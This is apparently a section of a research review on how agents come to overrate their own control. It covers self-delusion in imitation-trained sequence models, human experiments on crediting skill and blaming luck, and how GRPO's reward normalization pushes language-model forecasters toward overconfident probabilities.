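### Treating one's own actions as evidence

A network that predicts results as well as actions can make a different mistake. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that box. A model learns from records that show the expert's choices and their results but not what the expert knew.

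As a predictor, the model works well. Before the expert chooses, it gives each box a probability of one half. Once the expert opens box 1, it correctly predicts a prize, because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is:

P(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

When the model chooses instead, it picks a box at random, say box 1, and that choice becomes part of the history it uses for its next prediction. The same formula again gives a probability of 1, but the model will find a frog half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

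The model's forecast equals the expert's success rate. If the expert opened the right box only 90 percent of the time, the model would predict a prize with probability 0.9 but find one only half the time. The expert's hidden knowledge causes this inflation, which would occur even without outcome noise.

The remedy in theory is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, which the causal reasoning literature writes as do(action). An action that the model chose without knowing where the prize is carries no information about its location, so the calculation should leave out the factor for how likely the expert was to choose it. What remains is the starting probability:

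P(prize in 1 | do(open 1)) = ½.

The model may still learn from what it finds in the box.

Self-delusion can even make a model assign a higher probability to a lever being the best after losing on it. Ortega and colleagues also tried five levers, one of which pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert picks the best lever 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. A model that imitates this expert starts with a 20 percent probability that any given lever is the best. If it pulls one and loses, that probability should fall to 8 percent. But the model also treats its own pull as evidence, as if the expert had made it, which multiplies the lever's odds against each of the others by 6. The loss divides those odds by only 3, so the probability rises to 33 percent.

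In one sample run, the model pulled the same wrong lever in 19 of 20 rounds and won only 5 times. Two of the three runs with this error settled on a wrong lever, while all three runs that treated actions as interventions came to favour the best lever. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) describes the same tendency to repeat an arbitrary first action, which it calls latching.

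Ortega and colleagues argue that conditioning on a return is a related mistake. Setting a target is also a choice, but the network treats the target as information about the world. When Villaflor and colleagues set the target to the highest recorded return, the network in effect treated that target as evidence that the car in front would speed away.

### Training on the agent's own results

To calculate the effect of an intervention, the model would need to know what the expert knew and how that knowledge affected the expert's choices. Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that doesn't require this information. The model acts, and the expert then reveals what it would have done in the same position. The method requires an expert during training, and they leave open how to do the same with fixed records.

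In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) instead retrain the model on its own behaviour. In the two-box game, half of its new records would contain frogs, so it would learn to predict a prize half the time.

One test used a padlock with 15 switches. Ten of the code's settings were the same in every game, and the other five changed at random. The experts in the original records always knew the whole code, so the model learned to predict that the lock would open after a single attempt. Retraining the model on its own games, with failed attempts marked as failures, cut the gap between its predicted and true chances of opening the lock from 1.39 to 0.18 on a standard measure of divergence. Its accuracy at the game rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 percent.

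The new records must include real results. Ortega and colleagues warn that retraining a language model on its own text without marking what was false will only confirm its delusions.

Copying the records can also make an agent underrate itself. In another of Douglas and colleagues' games, the agent plays three cards, each a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. The records come from random players, who win only a quarter of the time after starting with a diamond. An agent that copies the winners therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. But whenever it starts with a diamond, it plays two more and wins. It chooses its first card as if a random player would choose the other two. Retraining fixes this too, because each round on its own games doubles the odds of starting with a diamond.

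### Whether these agents overrate their control

Decision Transformer predicts only actions. The operator sets its target, which isn't a forecast, so an agent that earns 1 with a target of 100 hasn't necessarily overestimated anything. An agent that knew the odds but cared only about getting exactly 100 would make the same choice. Decision Transformer acts as if it controlled luck, but its choices alone don't show that it has an inflated self-model.

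Trajectory Transformer, which Villaflor and colleagues also tested, does forecast results as well as actions, and it searches for the sequence with the highest predicted return. If one action gives a reward of 10 or −10 with equal probability and another gives 6 or 4, the search picks the first action and forecasts 10, although that action's average reward is 0. The network may predict the odds of each result correctly, but the search picks the lucky result as if the agent could choose it. This inflated forecast does depend on outcome noise, because if each action had only one possible result, the search would have no lucky result to pick.

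The model in the two-box game most clearly overestimates its control. It predicts with certainty that it will find a prize whichever box it chooses, which would be correct only if opening a box put the prize inside.

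## Laboratory experiments on how people explain wins and losses

Psychologists and economists have tested several of these mechanisms on people, who can report their beliefs about their own skill as well as act on them. People in these experiments often take too much credit for success. Inflated views of ability appear less consistently across experiments, and noise alone rarely explains them.

### Telling a poor shot from bad luck

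In *Blaming luck, claiming skill*, Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues (2025) had people play a version of whack-a-mole on a touchscreen. A cartoon mole popped up for 0.8 seconds, the player tapped it, and the screen showed good or bad feedback. In skill periods, the feedback was good if the tap landed close enough to the mole's centre. In random periods, the feedback had a 50% chance of being good, wherever the tap landed. The periods switched without warning, about every 29 trials. After each tap, players said which kind of period they thought they were in and how confident they were.

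The researchers set the boundary for good feedback at each player's median distance from the centre in an earlier session, so that about half the taps would succeed in either kind of period. They recruited 66 players and excluded 15 who did no better than guessing or who nearly always gave the same answer or confidence rating.

The remaining 51 players answered "skill" more often after good feedback than after bad. A slight tendency of this kind is reasonable, because players succeeded on 56 percent of taps in skill periods and 50 percent in random ones, so a success multiplies the odds of a skill period by 1.12. But the tendency was strong enough to cause systematic mistakes. Players were less accurate after successes in random periods and after failures in skill periods.

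To find out why, Okamoto and colleagues fitted a model to each player's answers. The modelled player has a private boundary, θ, and expects good feedback whenever a tap lands inside it. Each mismatch between expected and actual feedback counts as evidence of a random period, and the evidence z fades over time:

z_t = αe_t + γz_(t−1), and P("random") = σ(z_t + β).

Here e is 1 for a mismatch and 0 otherwise, γ is the share of earlier evidence that remains, and σ is the logistic function. The sensitivity α and the constant β can each take one value after good feedback and another after bad.

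On average, the fitted private boundary was almost twice as far from the centre as the true one. Suppose the true boundary is 10 millimetres from the centre, a player thinks it is 20, and she taps at 15. In a skill period she gets bad feedback, which she didn't expect, so she suspects chance. In a random period she gets good feedback half the time, and because she expected it, she sees no sign of luck. Her mistake about her accuracy is enough to make her blame luck for failures and take credit for lucky successes, even if she weighs good and bad feedback equally.

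The researchers then simplified the model in different ways and compared the versions using the Akaike information criterion (AIC). AIC measures how poorly a model fits the data and adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter, so a lower score is better.

| Version of the model | Mean AIC |
|---|---|
| Full model | 463.9 |
| Same sensitivity α after good and bad feedback | 483.3 |
| Same constant β after good and bad feedback | 502.0 |
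| Private boundary fixed at the true one | 525.5 |

Removing the inflated boundary worsened the fit most, so perceived ability explained more than either difference in how players treated good and bad feedback. One of those differences, a higher α after good feedback, worked against self-credit because it pushed players strongly toward answering "random" after an unexpected success. The constant β pushed them toward answering "skill" after any success.

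The inflated boundary did not raise reported confidence. Players' ratings looked more like those of simulated players with an accurate boundary than those with an inflated one. Players were overconfident only when they got bad feedback in a skill period and blamed it on chance, not when they credited themselves for success. The comparison with simulated players is indirect, because the researchers never fitted the model to the confidence ratings. The ratings also concerned the kind of period, not the chance of hitting the next mole. Still, the result suggests that an inflated self-model can affect people's decisions without affecting the confidence they report.

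The private boundary may also reflect something other than perceived ability, because a player who knew exactly where she had tapped but thought the game was generous would have the same high θ. Okamoto and colleagues consider this less likely, since players had 80 practice trials in which they learned the right answer each time, but they can't rule it out. In the earlier session, where players predicted their scores, the less accurate players overestimated themselves and the best slightly underestimated themselves. Estimates that lean toward the middle would produce that pattern without any general inflation. Since everyone played both kinds of period, the experiment can't show whether the randomness inflated players' self-models or whether those self-models were already inflated.

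### How explanations change beliefs about skill

Zamfir and Dayan looked for their cycle of beliefs and explanations in 122 people playing online. Players steered a square through a maze against the clock while the maze kept rotating, which changed the direction each arrow key moved the square. The game adjusted its difficulty so that players won about half the time. After every second game, players chose ability, the maze, the rotations or luck as the main cause of the result, then rated their skill on a slider.

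Both halves of the cycle appeared in the results. When players had rated their skill higher, they were more likely to credit their ability for a win and less likely to blame it for a loss. A result also changed their next skill rating more when they attributed it to ability. Their explanations partly followed the facts, too. They blamed the maze more for losses when the route was longer, and blamed bad luck more when they had pressed more of the right keys.

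Overall, players credited their ability for wins more than they blamed it for losses, which should inflate their beliefs about their ability. But in the fitted learning models, they adjusted those beliefs in larger steps after losses than after wins, especially when they blamed themselves, which should deflate them. Zamfir and Dayan suggest that the two tendencies may balance each other, with taking credit for wins protecting people's self-image while they learn from their mistakes.

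The researchers could not tell which tendency was stronger, because the adjusting difficulty kept everyone near a 50 percent win rate and they had no independent measure of skill to compare with the ratings. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the cycle exists, but not that it leaves people with inflated beliefs.

### Step sizes measured from choices

Experiments with slot machines have often found the opposite asymmetry, with people adjusting their expectations more after good surprises than after bad ones. In *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017) had two groups of 20 people choose repeatedly between pairs of symbols that paid out with different probabilities. The group that saw only the result of the symbol they chose learned more from results that were better than expected than from results that were worse.

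The other group also saw what the symbol they rejected would have paid. The asymmetry reversed for that symbol, and people learned more from its bad results than from its good ones. They therefore gave more weight to whatever supported their choice, not simply to good news.

To check that this wasn't just a habit of repeating earlier choices, the researchers compared several models using the Bayesian information criterion, for which lower is also better. A model with one step size for confirming results and another for disconfirming ones scored 155.0, compared with 165.2 for a model built around repetition and 179.1 for one with a single step size.

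In one pair of symbols, both paid out half the time, like the two equally good levers on the slot machine. People with a stronger learning bias favoured one of the two more consistently. In the group that saw only their own results, the average bias, measured as (a₊ − a₋)/(a₊ + a₋), was 0.76 in the more biased half and 0.11 in the less biased half. These figures suggest how much people might have overvalued their favourite, since learners with these biases would eventually value a symbol that pays out half the time at 0.88 and 0.56 on average, respectively, although it is worth 0.50.

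These values were calculated from the players' choices, since nobody asked the players what they expected to win. Picking a favourite also doesn't reduce a player's average winnings when both symbols are equally good, but it is how someone who overrated their control would behave.

The experiment also roughly tests whether noisier rewards strengthen the learning bias itself. In another pair of symbols, one paid out 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent, so each result was somewhat more predictable than at 50 percent. The researchers found no sign that the bias differed between the pairs. With 20 people per group and a modest difference in noise, they could have missed a small effect.

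The direction of the asymmetry seems to depend on the task. A mistake in a maze can teach a player what to do better next time, whereas picking a losing symbol involves no skill that the player could improve. Okamoto and colleagues suggest that people may also give more weight to whichever feedback is more informative. In their game, bad feedback could result from a poor tap or bad luck, while good feedback after a poor tap was clearly due to luck. If they are right, larger steps after success are not a fixed feature of how people learn.

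### Confidence while learning from rewards

In *Contextual influence on confidence judgments in human reinforcement learning*, Lebreton, Bacily and colleagues (2019) had participants choose between two symbols, state how confident they were, and then see the result. With some pairs of symbols, participants could gain, and with others they could lose. For some pairs, they saw only the result of their choice, and for others they also saw the result of the alternative. In every pair, one symbol gave the better result 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent.

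In the first of two experiments, 18 people rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They chose equally well with gains and losses but were more confident with gains. In the second, 18 new people estimated their probability of being correct, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest answers. On the trials that counted for this payment, the computer drew a random number between 50 and 100. If the number was above the stated confidence, the participant played a lottery with that number as the percent chance of winning. Otherwise, the participant won if the choice had been correct. Someone who claimed 90 percent confidence but had only a 70 percent chance of being correct would miss out on better lotteries, such as one with an 80 percent chance of winning.

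Subtracting the actual share of correct choices from average confidence gives the overconfidence in percentage points:

| | Saw only their own result | Saw both results |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | +14.0 | +2.5 |
| Losses | +1.6 | about −1.8 |

The last figure follows from the overall average of 4.1 points, which was not significantly different from zero. Overconfidence was large only when people were winning money and couldn't see what they had passed up. Showing them the result of the option they hadn't chosen removed most of the error. The outcomes were equally random in all four conditions, so noise alone can't explain the differences.

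Lebreton and colleagues attribute the effect of gains on confidence to context value, a running estimate of how well a pair of symbols tends to pay. People were more confident when this estimate was higher, in effect treating a high-paying environment as evidence of their own competence, even though people don't necessarily choose better when a pair pays well.

*Linking confidence biases to reinforcement-learning processes* (2023) links such errors to how people learn. Across several experiments, people remained overconfident even though they saw a result after every choice. The model that best explained their choices was one in which people give more weight to confirming results and judge rewards relative to their context. Their confidence also depended too much on the learned value of the option they had chosen.

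Suppose someone values two options at 0.9 and 0.7, and another two at 0.4 and 0.2. The gap is 0.2 in both pairs, so the values alone give no reason to be surer of the choice in the first pair. Someone who looks mainly at the chosen option's value will still feel surer of that choice. Confirming updates make this worse by raising the value the person assigns to whatever they choose.

The learning biases inferred from each person's choices also predicted that person's errors in confidence. This is the most direct evidence from people that lopsided learning and inflated stated confidence go together. It is still a correlation, because nobody changed the participants' step sizes to see whether their confidence would change.

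### Judging oneself by a selective record

In *Disposed to Be Overconfident*, Gödker, Odean and Smeets (2025) experimentally changed a factor that could inflate people's beliefs. They tested the idea that investors judge their skill by counting the stocks they sold at a gain and at a loss, and overlook the ones they still hold. This idea is simpler than Odean's earlier model with Gervais, in which traders take too much credit for success.

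In the experiment, people picked five stocks from a list and then added four more one at a time. They did this twice, making 18 picks. A quarter of the stocks on each list were good, with a price that rose in 60 percent of periods, while the price of the others rose in 40 percent. Each pick was based on three earlier price changes, so people could do somewhat better than the 4.5 good stocks they would get on average by picking at random.

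The computer selected which stocks to sell. For one group it sold stocks that had gained since purchase, and for the other it sold stocks that had lost, whenever the portfolio contained any. Participants in both groups could also see the gains and losses on the stocks they still held.

| | Computer sold winners | Computer sold losers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 139 | 162 |
| Sales at a gain, out of 8 | 7.74 | 0.98 |
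| Average profit | $17.92 | $18.01 |
| Good stocks picked, out of 18 | 5.80 | 5.76 |
| Good stocks they thought they had picked | 7.82 | 6.86 |
| Stated chance of ranking in the top half next time | 59.3% | 47.4% |

The groups were equally skilled and earned the same, but their confidence differed by 12 percentage points. The computer assigned people to groups at random, so its sales caused the difference. Both groups overestimated how many good stocks they had picked, one by 2.0 and the other by 1.1. But people whose losing stocks were sold put their chance of ranking in the top half slightly below 50 percent, so a selective record can also lower someone's opinion of how they compare with others.

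Noise makes this mistake possible because random price changes give most portfolios both winners and losers, whatever the owner's skill. An owner who counts only some results can therefore think the portfolio did much better or worse than it did, depending on which results they count.

Outside the laboratory, Gödker and colleagues surveyed clients of a Dutch financial institution and compared their answers with their trading records. The 415 who reported their sales remembered an average of 4.2 gains when they had made 2.2, but remembered the number of losses about correctly. Those who remembered more gains relative to losses also ranked their own performance higher, even after the researchers accounted for their actual performance. But the full sample of 1,479 investors hardly overrated themselves, placing themselves on average at the 55.7th percentile when their true average was the 54.7th.

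### Blaming the world for one's own shortfall

In Heidhues and colleagues' theory of misguided learning, someone who is certain of an inflated ability blames the world for poor results, acts on that belief, and gets worse results. Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, tested this on 171 men, mostly students in Bonn. The men took an IQ test and estimated how they ranked, but didn't learn their results. They then had four attempts to guess a hidden number between −10 and 10. After each guess they saw a payoff of

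20 + 0.8 × (28.6A + Φ − 0.48|e − Φ|),

plus a tiny random amount, where A is the man's rank as a fraction, Φ is the hidden number and e is his guess. He received tables showing which ranks and numbers would fit each payoff.

Suppose the hidden number is 0, which is also the first guess the instructions recommend. A man who ranks himself 15 percentiles too high and won't doubt that rank would start with the correct guess, then move to about −3, −5 and −6.

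In a comparison condition, the feedback after later guesses still depended on the first guess, so a man's mistakes could not mislead him further. The table shows the average guess minus the true number, based on the researchers' estimates.

| | Second guess | Third guess | Fourth guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, new feedback each time | −3.7 | −4.2 | −4.5 |
| Overconfident, feedback on first guess only | −3.1 | −2.7 | −2.7 |
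| Underconfident, new feedback each time | +3.1 | +1.7 | +1.6 |
| Underconfident, feedback on first guess only | +3.4 | +3.0 | +3.1 |

New feedback led overconfident men further from the truth and helped underconfident men correct themselves, as the theory predicts. But the overconfident men's errors were about 40 percent smaller than predicted. Götte and Kozakiewicz attribute much of this gap to men revising their opinion of their own rank. The average overestimate among the overconfident fell from 29.4 to 16.5 percentiles during the experiment. Some of that drop could come from imprecise measurement, since people who look extreme on one measurement tend to look less extreme on the next. Still, there is no sign that the feedback inflated their self-models.

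The men made mistakes because many combinations of rank and number fitted the same payoff. Noise played almost no part, because the random amount was too small to affect what they could infer. The men were not generally overconfident to begin with. As many underestimated their rank as overestimated it, and on average the whole group overestimated by about 4 percentiles.

*How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?* (Marray, Krishna and Tang, 2020) tested the same theory in a setting closer to school. People recruited online took five short verbal reasoning tests, and a computer gave them credit for only half their correct answers. They knew that it marked some correct answers wrong, but not how many. After each mark, they bid for the chance to take an extra test with accurate marking, and their bids revealed how well they thought they could do. If someone got a mark of 2 and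 bid as if they expected 5 correct answers, the researchers inferred that they thought the computer credited 40 percent of correct answers.

Of 226 recruits, 189 passed the attention checks. Before receiving any feedback, these participants overestimated their score by an average of 2.45 questions out of eight, so the faulty marking can't have caused this substantial inflation.

The evidence for misguided learning was weaker than in Bonn. According to the researchers' statistical model, overconfident people's belief about the share of correct answers credited fell by 0.05 over the experiment. In a direct comparison with the first round, this belief was nearly 0.04 lower in each of the next three rounds, but not significantly lower in the fifth. Overconfident people also cut their time on the questions by 14 seconds more per round than the others did, but this difference was only marginally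 significant. The researchers found no clear effect among the others, but there were only 40 of them.

The way they measured beliefs adds some doubt. They divided each mark by the score implied by the bid, so someone who did badly on one test could appear to trust the marker less even if their opinion of the marker hadn't changed.

### What carries over to artificial agents

People have reasons to think well of themselves that an algorithm need not have. To measure how much this matters, Götte and Kozakiewicz repeated their experiment with 155 men whose payoffs depended on a stranger's IQ rank instead of their own. Men who overestimated the stranger ended up an average of 1.14 closer to the hidden number than men who overestimated themselves. They were also more likely to correct their opinion fully (27 percent compared with 18 percent). But men who underestimated themselves corrected their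 opinion more readily than men who underestimated the stranger.

Misguided learning weakened but didn't disappear when people had no motive to protect their self-image. An artificial agent could therefore make the same mistake if it started with an inflated estimate of its ability and revised it slowly. The experiment gives no evidence that the agent would acquire that inflated estimate through misguided learning.

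Zamfir and Dayan's results also suggest that crediting ability for success doesn't require self-interest. A week after playing, 92 of their participants judged games that they believed someone else had played, but which were mirror-image recordings of their own. They attributed wins to ability more than they did losses, and this difference was even larger than when they judged themselves. By contrast, they changed their skill estimates in larger steps after losses than after wins only when the skill was their own. A program that learned from human explanations of success and failure could pick up the habit of crediting ability for success even if it had no self-interest.

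Other errors could arise from how a developer builds the agent. An agent that keeps only its successful attempts in memory, and estimates its success rate from them, would make the same mistake as the investors who counted only their sales. An agent that used the value of its situation as a measure of its competence would become overconfident wherever rewards were plentiful. Jiang and colleagues found that raising Qwen's internal signal that things were going well also made it more confident in its mathematics answers, which suggests such a link. Neither error requires an ego. A complete record could prevent the first, and a separate estimate of ability could prevent the second.

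All the people in these experiments had already spent years forming opinions of themselves. The researchers could only measure those opinions, not reset them as an experimenter can with artificial agents.

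## Training language models on outcomes decided partly by chance

Several research groups have trained copies of one language model, differing in a single setting, to forecast uncertain events. The model states a probability, and its reward depends on that probability and on whether the event happens. The reward is usually a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true belief. One example is the Brier score, with a minus sign in front so that higher is better. Another is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened.

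With a proper scoring rule, the honest forecast gets the highest average reward, however noisy the events are. Standard GRPO can still train models to exaggerate their forecasts, because it rescales the rewards before the models learn from them.

### How the algorithms compare responses

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) compared GRPO with two other policy gradient methods, PPO and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), and with a version of GRPO that skips one step. The methods differ in how they estimate a response's advantage. Suppose a model gives four responses to a prompt, and the first earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0.

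| Method | How it estimates the advantage | First response | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Subtracts a second network's prediction of the reward, here 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| RLOO | Subtracts the average reward of the other three responses | +1.00 | −0.33 |
| GRPO without division | Subtracts the average reward of all four | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO | Subtracts the average of all four, then divides by their standard deviation, 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

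In this group the four methods differ only in scale. But GRPO's scale varies between groups because it divides by each group's standard deviation. Before clipping, PPO and RLOO give unbiased updates. GRPO without the division does too, apart from a constant factor of (G − 1)/G, where G is the number of responses in the group.

In forecasting, all responses in a group concern the same event, so they share the same luck. Subtracting the group's average reward removes that luck, as did the baseline that depended on the coin flip's result in the two-lever example. Dividing by the standard deviation has a different effect, because the standard deviation also depends on the event's outcome.

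### Made-up questions and gene experiments

Bereket and Leskovec's first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories. Each category had a probability chosen at random between 0 and 1, and each question in it had that probability of being answered "yes". In place of a language model, the experiment used a table of the probabilities of giving each forecast from 0.01 to 0.99 in each category. The reward was the logarithmic score.

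Standard GRPO produced forecasts of 0.99 for every category with a true probability above one half and 0.01 for every category below it. The other three methods produced forecasts close to the true probabilities.

In the second experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on real laboratory results. Biologists had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn down about 2,000 genes and measured how the activity of other genes in the cells changed. The model read the name of a gene and a list of 15 others that mark some trait of the cell. It estimated the percentage chance that turning down the first gene would strongly affect the trait. The effect was strong in half the cases, and the test used genes that did not appear in training.

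| | ECE, artificial questions | AUROC, artificial questions | ECE, gene experiments | AUROC, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

Forecasts from all four methods fell on the correct side of 50 percent about equally often, 75 percent of the time on the artificial questions and 67 or 68 percent on the gene experiments. A developer who tracked only this accuracy would not have noticed any problem.

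The gene comparison is somewhat harsh on GRPO. Its reward on validation questions began falling early in training, but the researchers tested it at the same late point as the others to see where it ended up. Stopping earlier would probably have given a milder result.

All four methods learned from equally noisy outcomes, so noise alone did not cause the overconfidence. But the division does harm only when outcomes are uncertain. If an event is certain to happen, 0.99 is the best forecast available, and pushing the model toward it is correct. In the gene experiments, some of the uncertainty may come from what the model doesn't know rather than from chance in the cells, but an outcome the model can't predict has the same effect on training either way.

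### Why dividing by the spread favours exaggeration

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7, and half of the model's sampled forecasts are 0.7 while the other half are 0.9. The table shows each forecast's reward under the logarithmic score, and its advantage after GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
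|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for saying 0.7 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| Reward for saying 0.9 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |
| GRPO advantage of 0.7 | −1 | +1 | −0.4 |
| GRPO advantage of 0.9 | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

The honest forecast scores about 0.15 higher on average. Compared with it, a forecast of 0.9 gains only 0.25 when the event happens and loses 1.10 when it doesn't, and that large loss should deter the model from exaggerating. But GRPO divides by a larger number when the scores are further apart, so the gain and the loss both have size 1 after the division. The forecast of 0.9 then comes out ahead because it gains more often than it loses.

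The same thing happens with 0.9 and 0.99, or with any other pair of forecasts. If the event happens more than half the time, the higher forecast has the higher average advantage, even if the two are not equally common in the group. If the event happens less than half the time, the lower forecast has the higher average advantage.

For a policy that gives many different forecasts, Bereket and Leskovec derive an approximate expression for GRPO's average estimate of the advantage of a forecast p̂:

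p(r(p̂, 1) − μ₁)/(σ₁ + ε) + (1 − p)(r(p̂, 0) − μ₀)/(σ₀ + ε).

Here p is the true probability of the event, and r(p̂, 1) is the reward for forecasting p̂ if the event happens. In that case, μ₁ is the average reward for the policy's forecasts, and σ₁ is the typical standard deviation of those rewards within a group. The terms with a 0 are the same quantities if the event doesn't happen, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Without the two denominators, the expression would be the true advantage.

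In the example, σ₁ is 0.13 and σ₀ is 0.55, so GRPO gives 4.4 times as much weight to the cases where the event happens. This has the same effect as multiplying the odds of the event, 7 to 3, by 4.4. The model therefore learns as if the event's probability were 0.91.

The distortion grows as the forecasts become more extreme. If they cluster tightly around some value m, the ratio σ₀/σ₁ is close to m/(1 − m), so GRPO in effect multiplies the true odds by the odds implied by the model's current forecasts. For an event with a true probability of 0.7, forecasts near 0.5 move toward the correct value of 0.70. But once they reach 0.70, the target becomes 0.84, and once they reach 0.84, it becomes 0.93. The target stays above the forecasts until they reach the highest value allowed.

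Bereket and Leskovec saw this loop when they computed GRPO's estimates for three simulated policies, with a true probability of 0.7. The estimates were accurate when the policy spread its forecasts evenly. They favoured exaggerated forecasts too much when the policy's forecasts gathered around 0.7, and even more when its forecasts were already near 1. Rewards based on the Brier score gave a similar pattern, as expected from the formula, because σ₀/σ₁ is the same for that score when forecasts are close together.

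### Forecasting real events

The same problem appears when models forecast the news. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. The model read headlines from before a chosen date, gave a probability, and received the negative Brier score as its reward.

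The model trained with standard GRPO made 39.3 percent of its forecasts below 10 percent or above 90 percent, compared with 7.9 percent for the model trained without the division. In one case, the GRPO model reasoned that Donald Trump was very unlikely to say "Ukraine" 20 times at a press event and gave a probability of exactly 0. Extreme forecasts can be reasonable, since many questions on such markets have a nearly certain answer, but a forecaster should almost never give a probability of 0.

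In this experiment, removing the division sometimes made the model switch between English and Chinese or write gibberish, so Turtel and colleagues added penalties for both. With those penalties and 100,000 more questions generated from sources such as news articles, learning from single, partly random outcomes made the model better calibrated. The version without division reached an ECE of 0.054, compared with 0.089 for the untrained model and 0.043 for the market.

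Many questions have more than two possible answers. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, extend the analysis to these. If outcome k has a true probability q(k), given the evidence the model has found, and σ(k) is the standard deviation of the forecasts' scores when k happens, the model learns as if the probability were proportional to

q(k) / (σ(k) + ε).

The distortion disappears only if σ(k) is the same for every outcome. It sharpens the forecast when more likely outcomes have smaller standard deviations, as in the example with 0.7 and 0.9. It can also flatten the forecast or change which outcome appears most likely. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and standard deviations of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, because the model's forecasts vary most for the first. The model then learns as if the probabilities were 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27. Normalization doesn't guarantee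 overconfidence, though Ye and colleagues found that it produced overconfidence in practice.

GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, was trained on 1,028 Polymarket events and tested on 230 later ones, most of which had several possible outcomes. It searched dated news articles before each forecast. For events with several outcomes, the Brier score is the sum of the squared errors across outcomes and ranges from 0 to 2.

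| | Brier score with division | Brier score without division |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Trained on the logarithmic score | 0.779 | 0.687 |

For comparison, the untrained model scored 0.731, and giving every outcome the same probability scored 0.771. Training with the division therefore made the model's forecasts worse, and about as bad as equal probabilities.

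The first row exaggerates the effect on honesty. The model trained with division produced 121 unusable answers out of 3,188, and the model trained without it produced 3. Unusable answers receive the worst possible score, and they account for about half of the gap in scores. This problem affects the second row less, with 10 and 13 unusable answers. When Ye and colleagues compared only questions on which both models gave usable forecasts, the model trained with division still scored significantly worse, mostly because its forecasts were less well calibrated. The two models picked the right outcome about equally often.

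The choice of scoring rule seems to matter less than the division. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares models trained on several rules, including the logarithmic, Brier and spherical scores. All the trained models had a lower Brier score and ECE than the model they started from.

### Replacing single outcomes with win rates

*Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, 2026) reaches a less favourable conclusion about learning from single outcomes. Its models estimate the probability that the team with the ball will win an American football game, given the situation at a particular play. Rewarding them with the Brier score against the game's actual result made their calibration worse.

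Singh and colleagues give two reasons. First, the result of one game is a very noisy measure of a team's chances of winning, so each update pulls the model toward predicting whatever happened in that game. Second, when the model reasons in words before it answers, training also makes that reasoning incoherent.

The first reason concerns the variance of the reward, because the honest forecast is still best on average. If a team wins from some situation with probability p, a forecast of p̂ has an expected squared error of

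(p̂ − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term is the same for every forecast, so it can't favour an exaggerated one. But with p = 0.7, a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.08 better than a forecast of 0.7 in the 70 percent of games that the team wins, and 0.32 worse in the rest. On average it scores only 0.04 worse. Detecting that difference takes many games, and every play in a game shares the same result, so a thousand plays from ten games provide only ten independent results.

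Singh and colleagues replaced each game's result with an estimated win rate, the share of past games that teams won from similar situations. When the win rate is 0.7, a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.04 worse than a forecast of 0.7 every time. They also kept training from changing the model's reasoning, either by having the model answer directly or by blocking updates to the words of its reasoning.

A 7-billion-parameter model that answered directly became as well calibrated as the betting market, and better calibrated than a much stronger general model without special training. But the stronger model and a simple table of estimated win rates both matched its Brier score, so the improvement doesn't prove that the model had learned anything subtle about football. The market still scored slightly better, which Singh and colleagues attribute to live information from the game.

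Replacing outcomes with win rates would also remove GRPO's normalization bias. Once the reward no longer depends on which team happened to win, dividing by the standard deviation can't give wins more weight than losses. So the success of the new reward doesn't show whether variance or normalization is generally more harmful.

Turtel and colleagues, Bereket and Leskovec, and Ye and colleagues all used single outcomes to train forecasters that were calibrated, or at least improved. Turtel and colleagues showed their model each question only once, because it memorized the results when questions were repeated. Their model also produced gibberish, which resembles the damage to reasoning that Singh and colleagues describe, and penalties reduced it. Training on single outcomes can evidently work, but it leaves more room for things to go wrong.

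Estimated win rates also have errors. A rate of 0.7 estimated from 100 independent games has a standard error of about 0.05, and the games may differ in ways that matter. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes the choice between the two kinds of reward as trading variance for bias.

### Rewards that contain no information

Noise is most extreme when a coin flip decides the reward, whatever the model answers. Every policy then earns the same reward on average, so the expected policy gradient is zero and an unbiased method should only drift at random. But Shao and colleagues reported that GRPO with random rewards made some Qwen models better at mathematics.

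Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested whether the algorithm was responsible. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with four algorithms. With random rewards, performance stayed flat under RLOO and under REBEL, a method that approximates a related form of policy gradient. PPO and GRPO changed performance considerably, with GRPO improving it in one run and worsening it in another.

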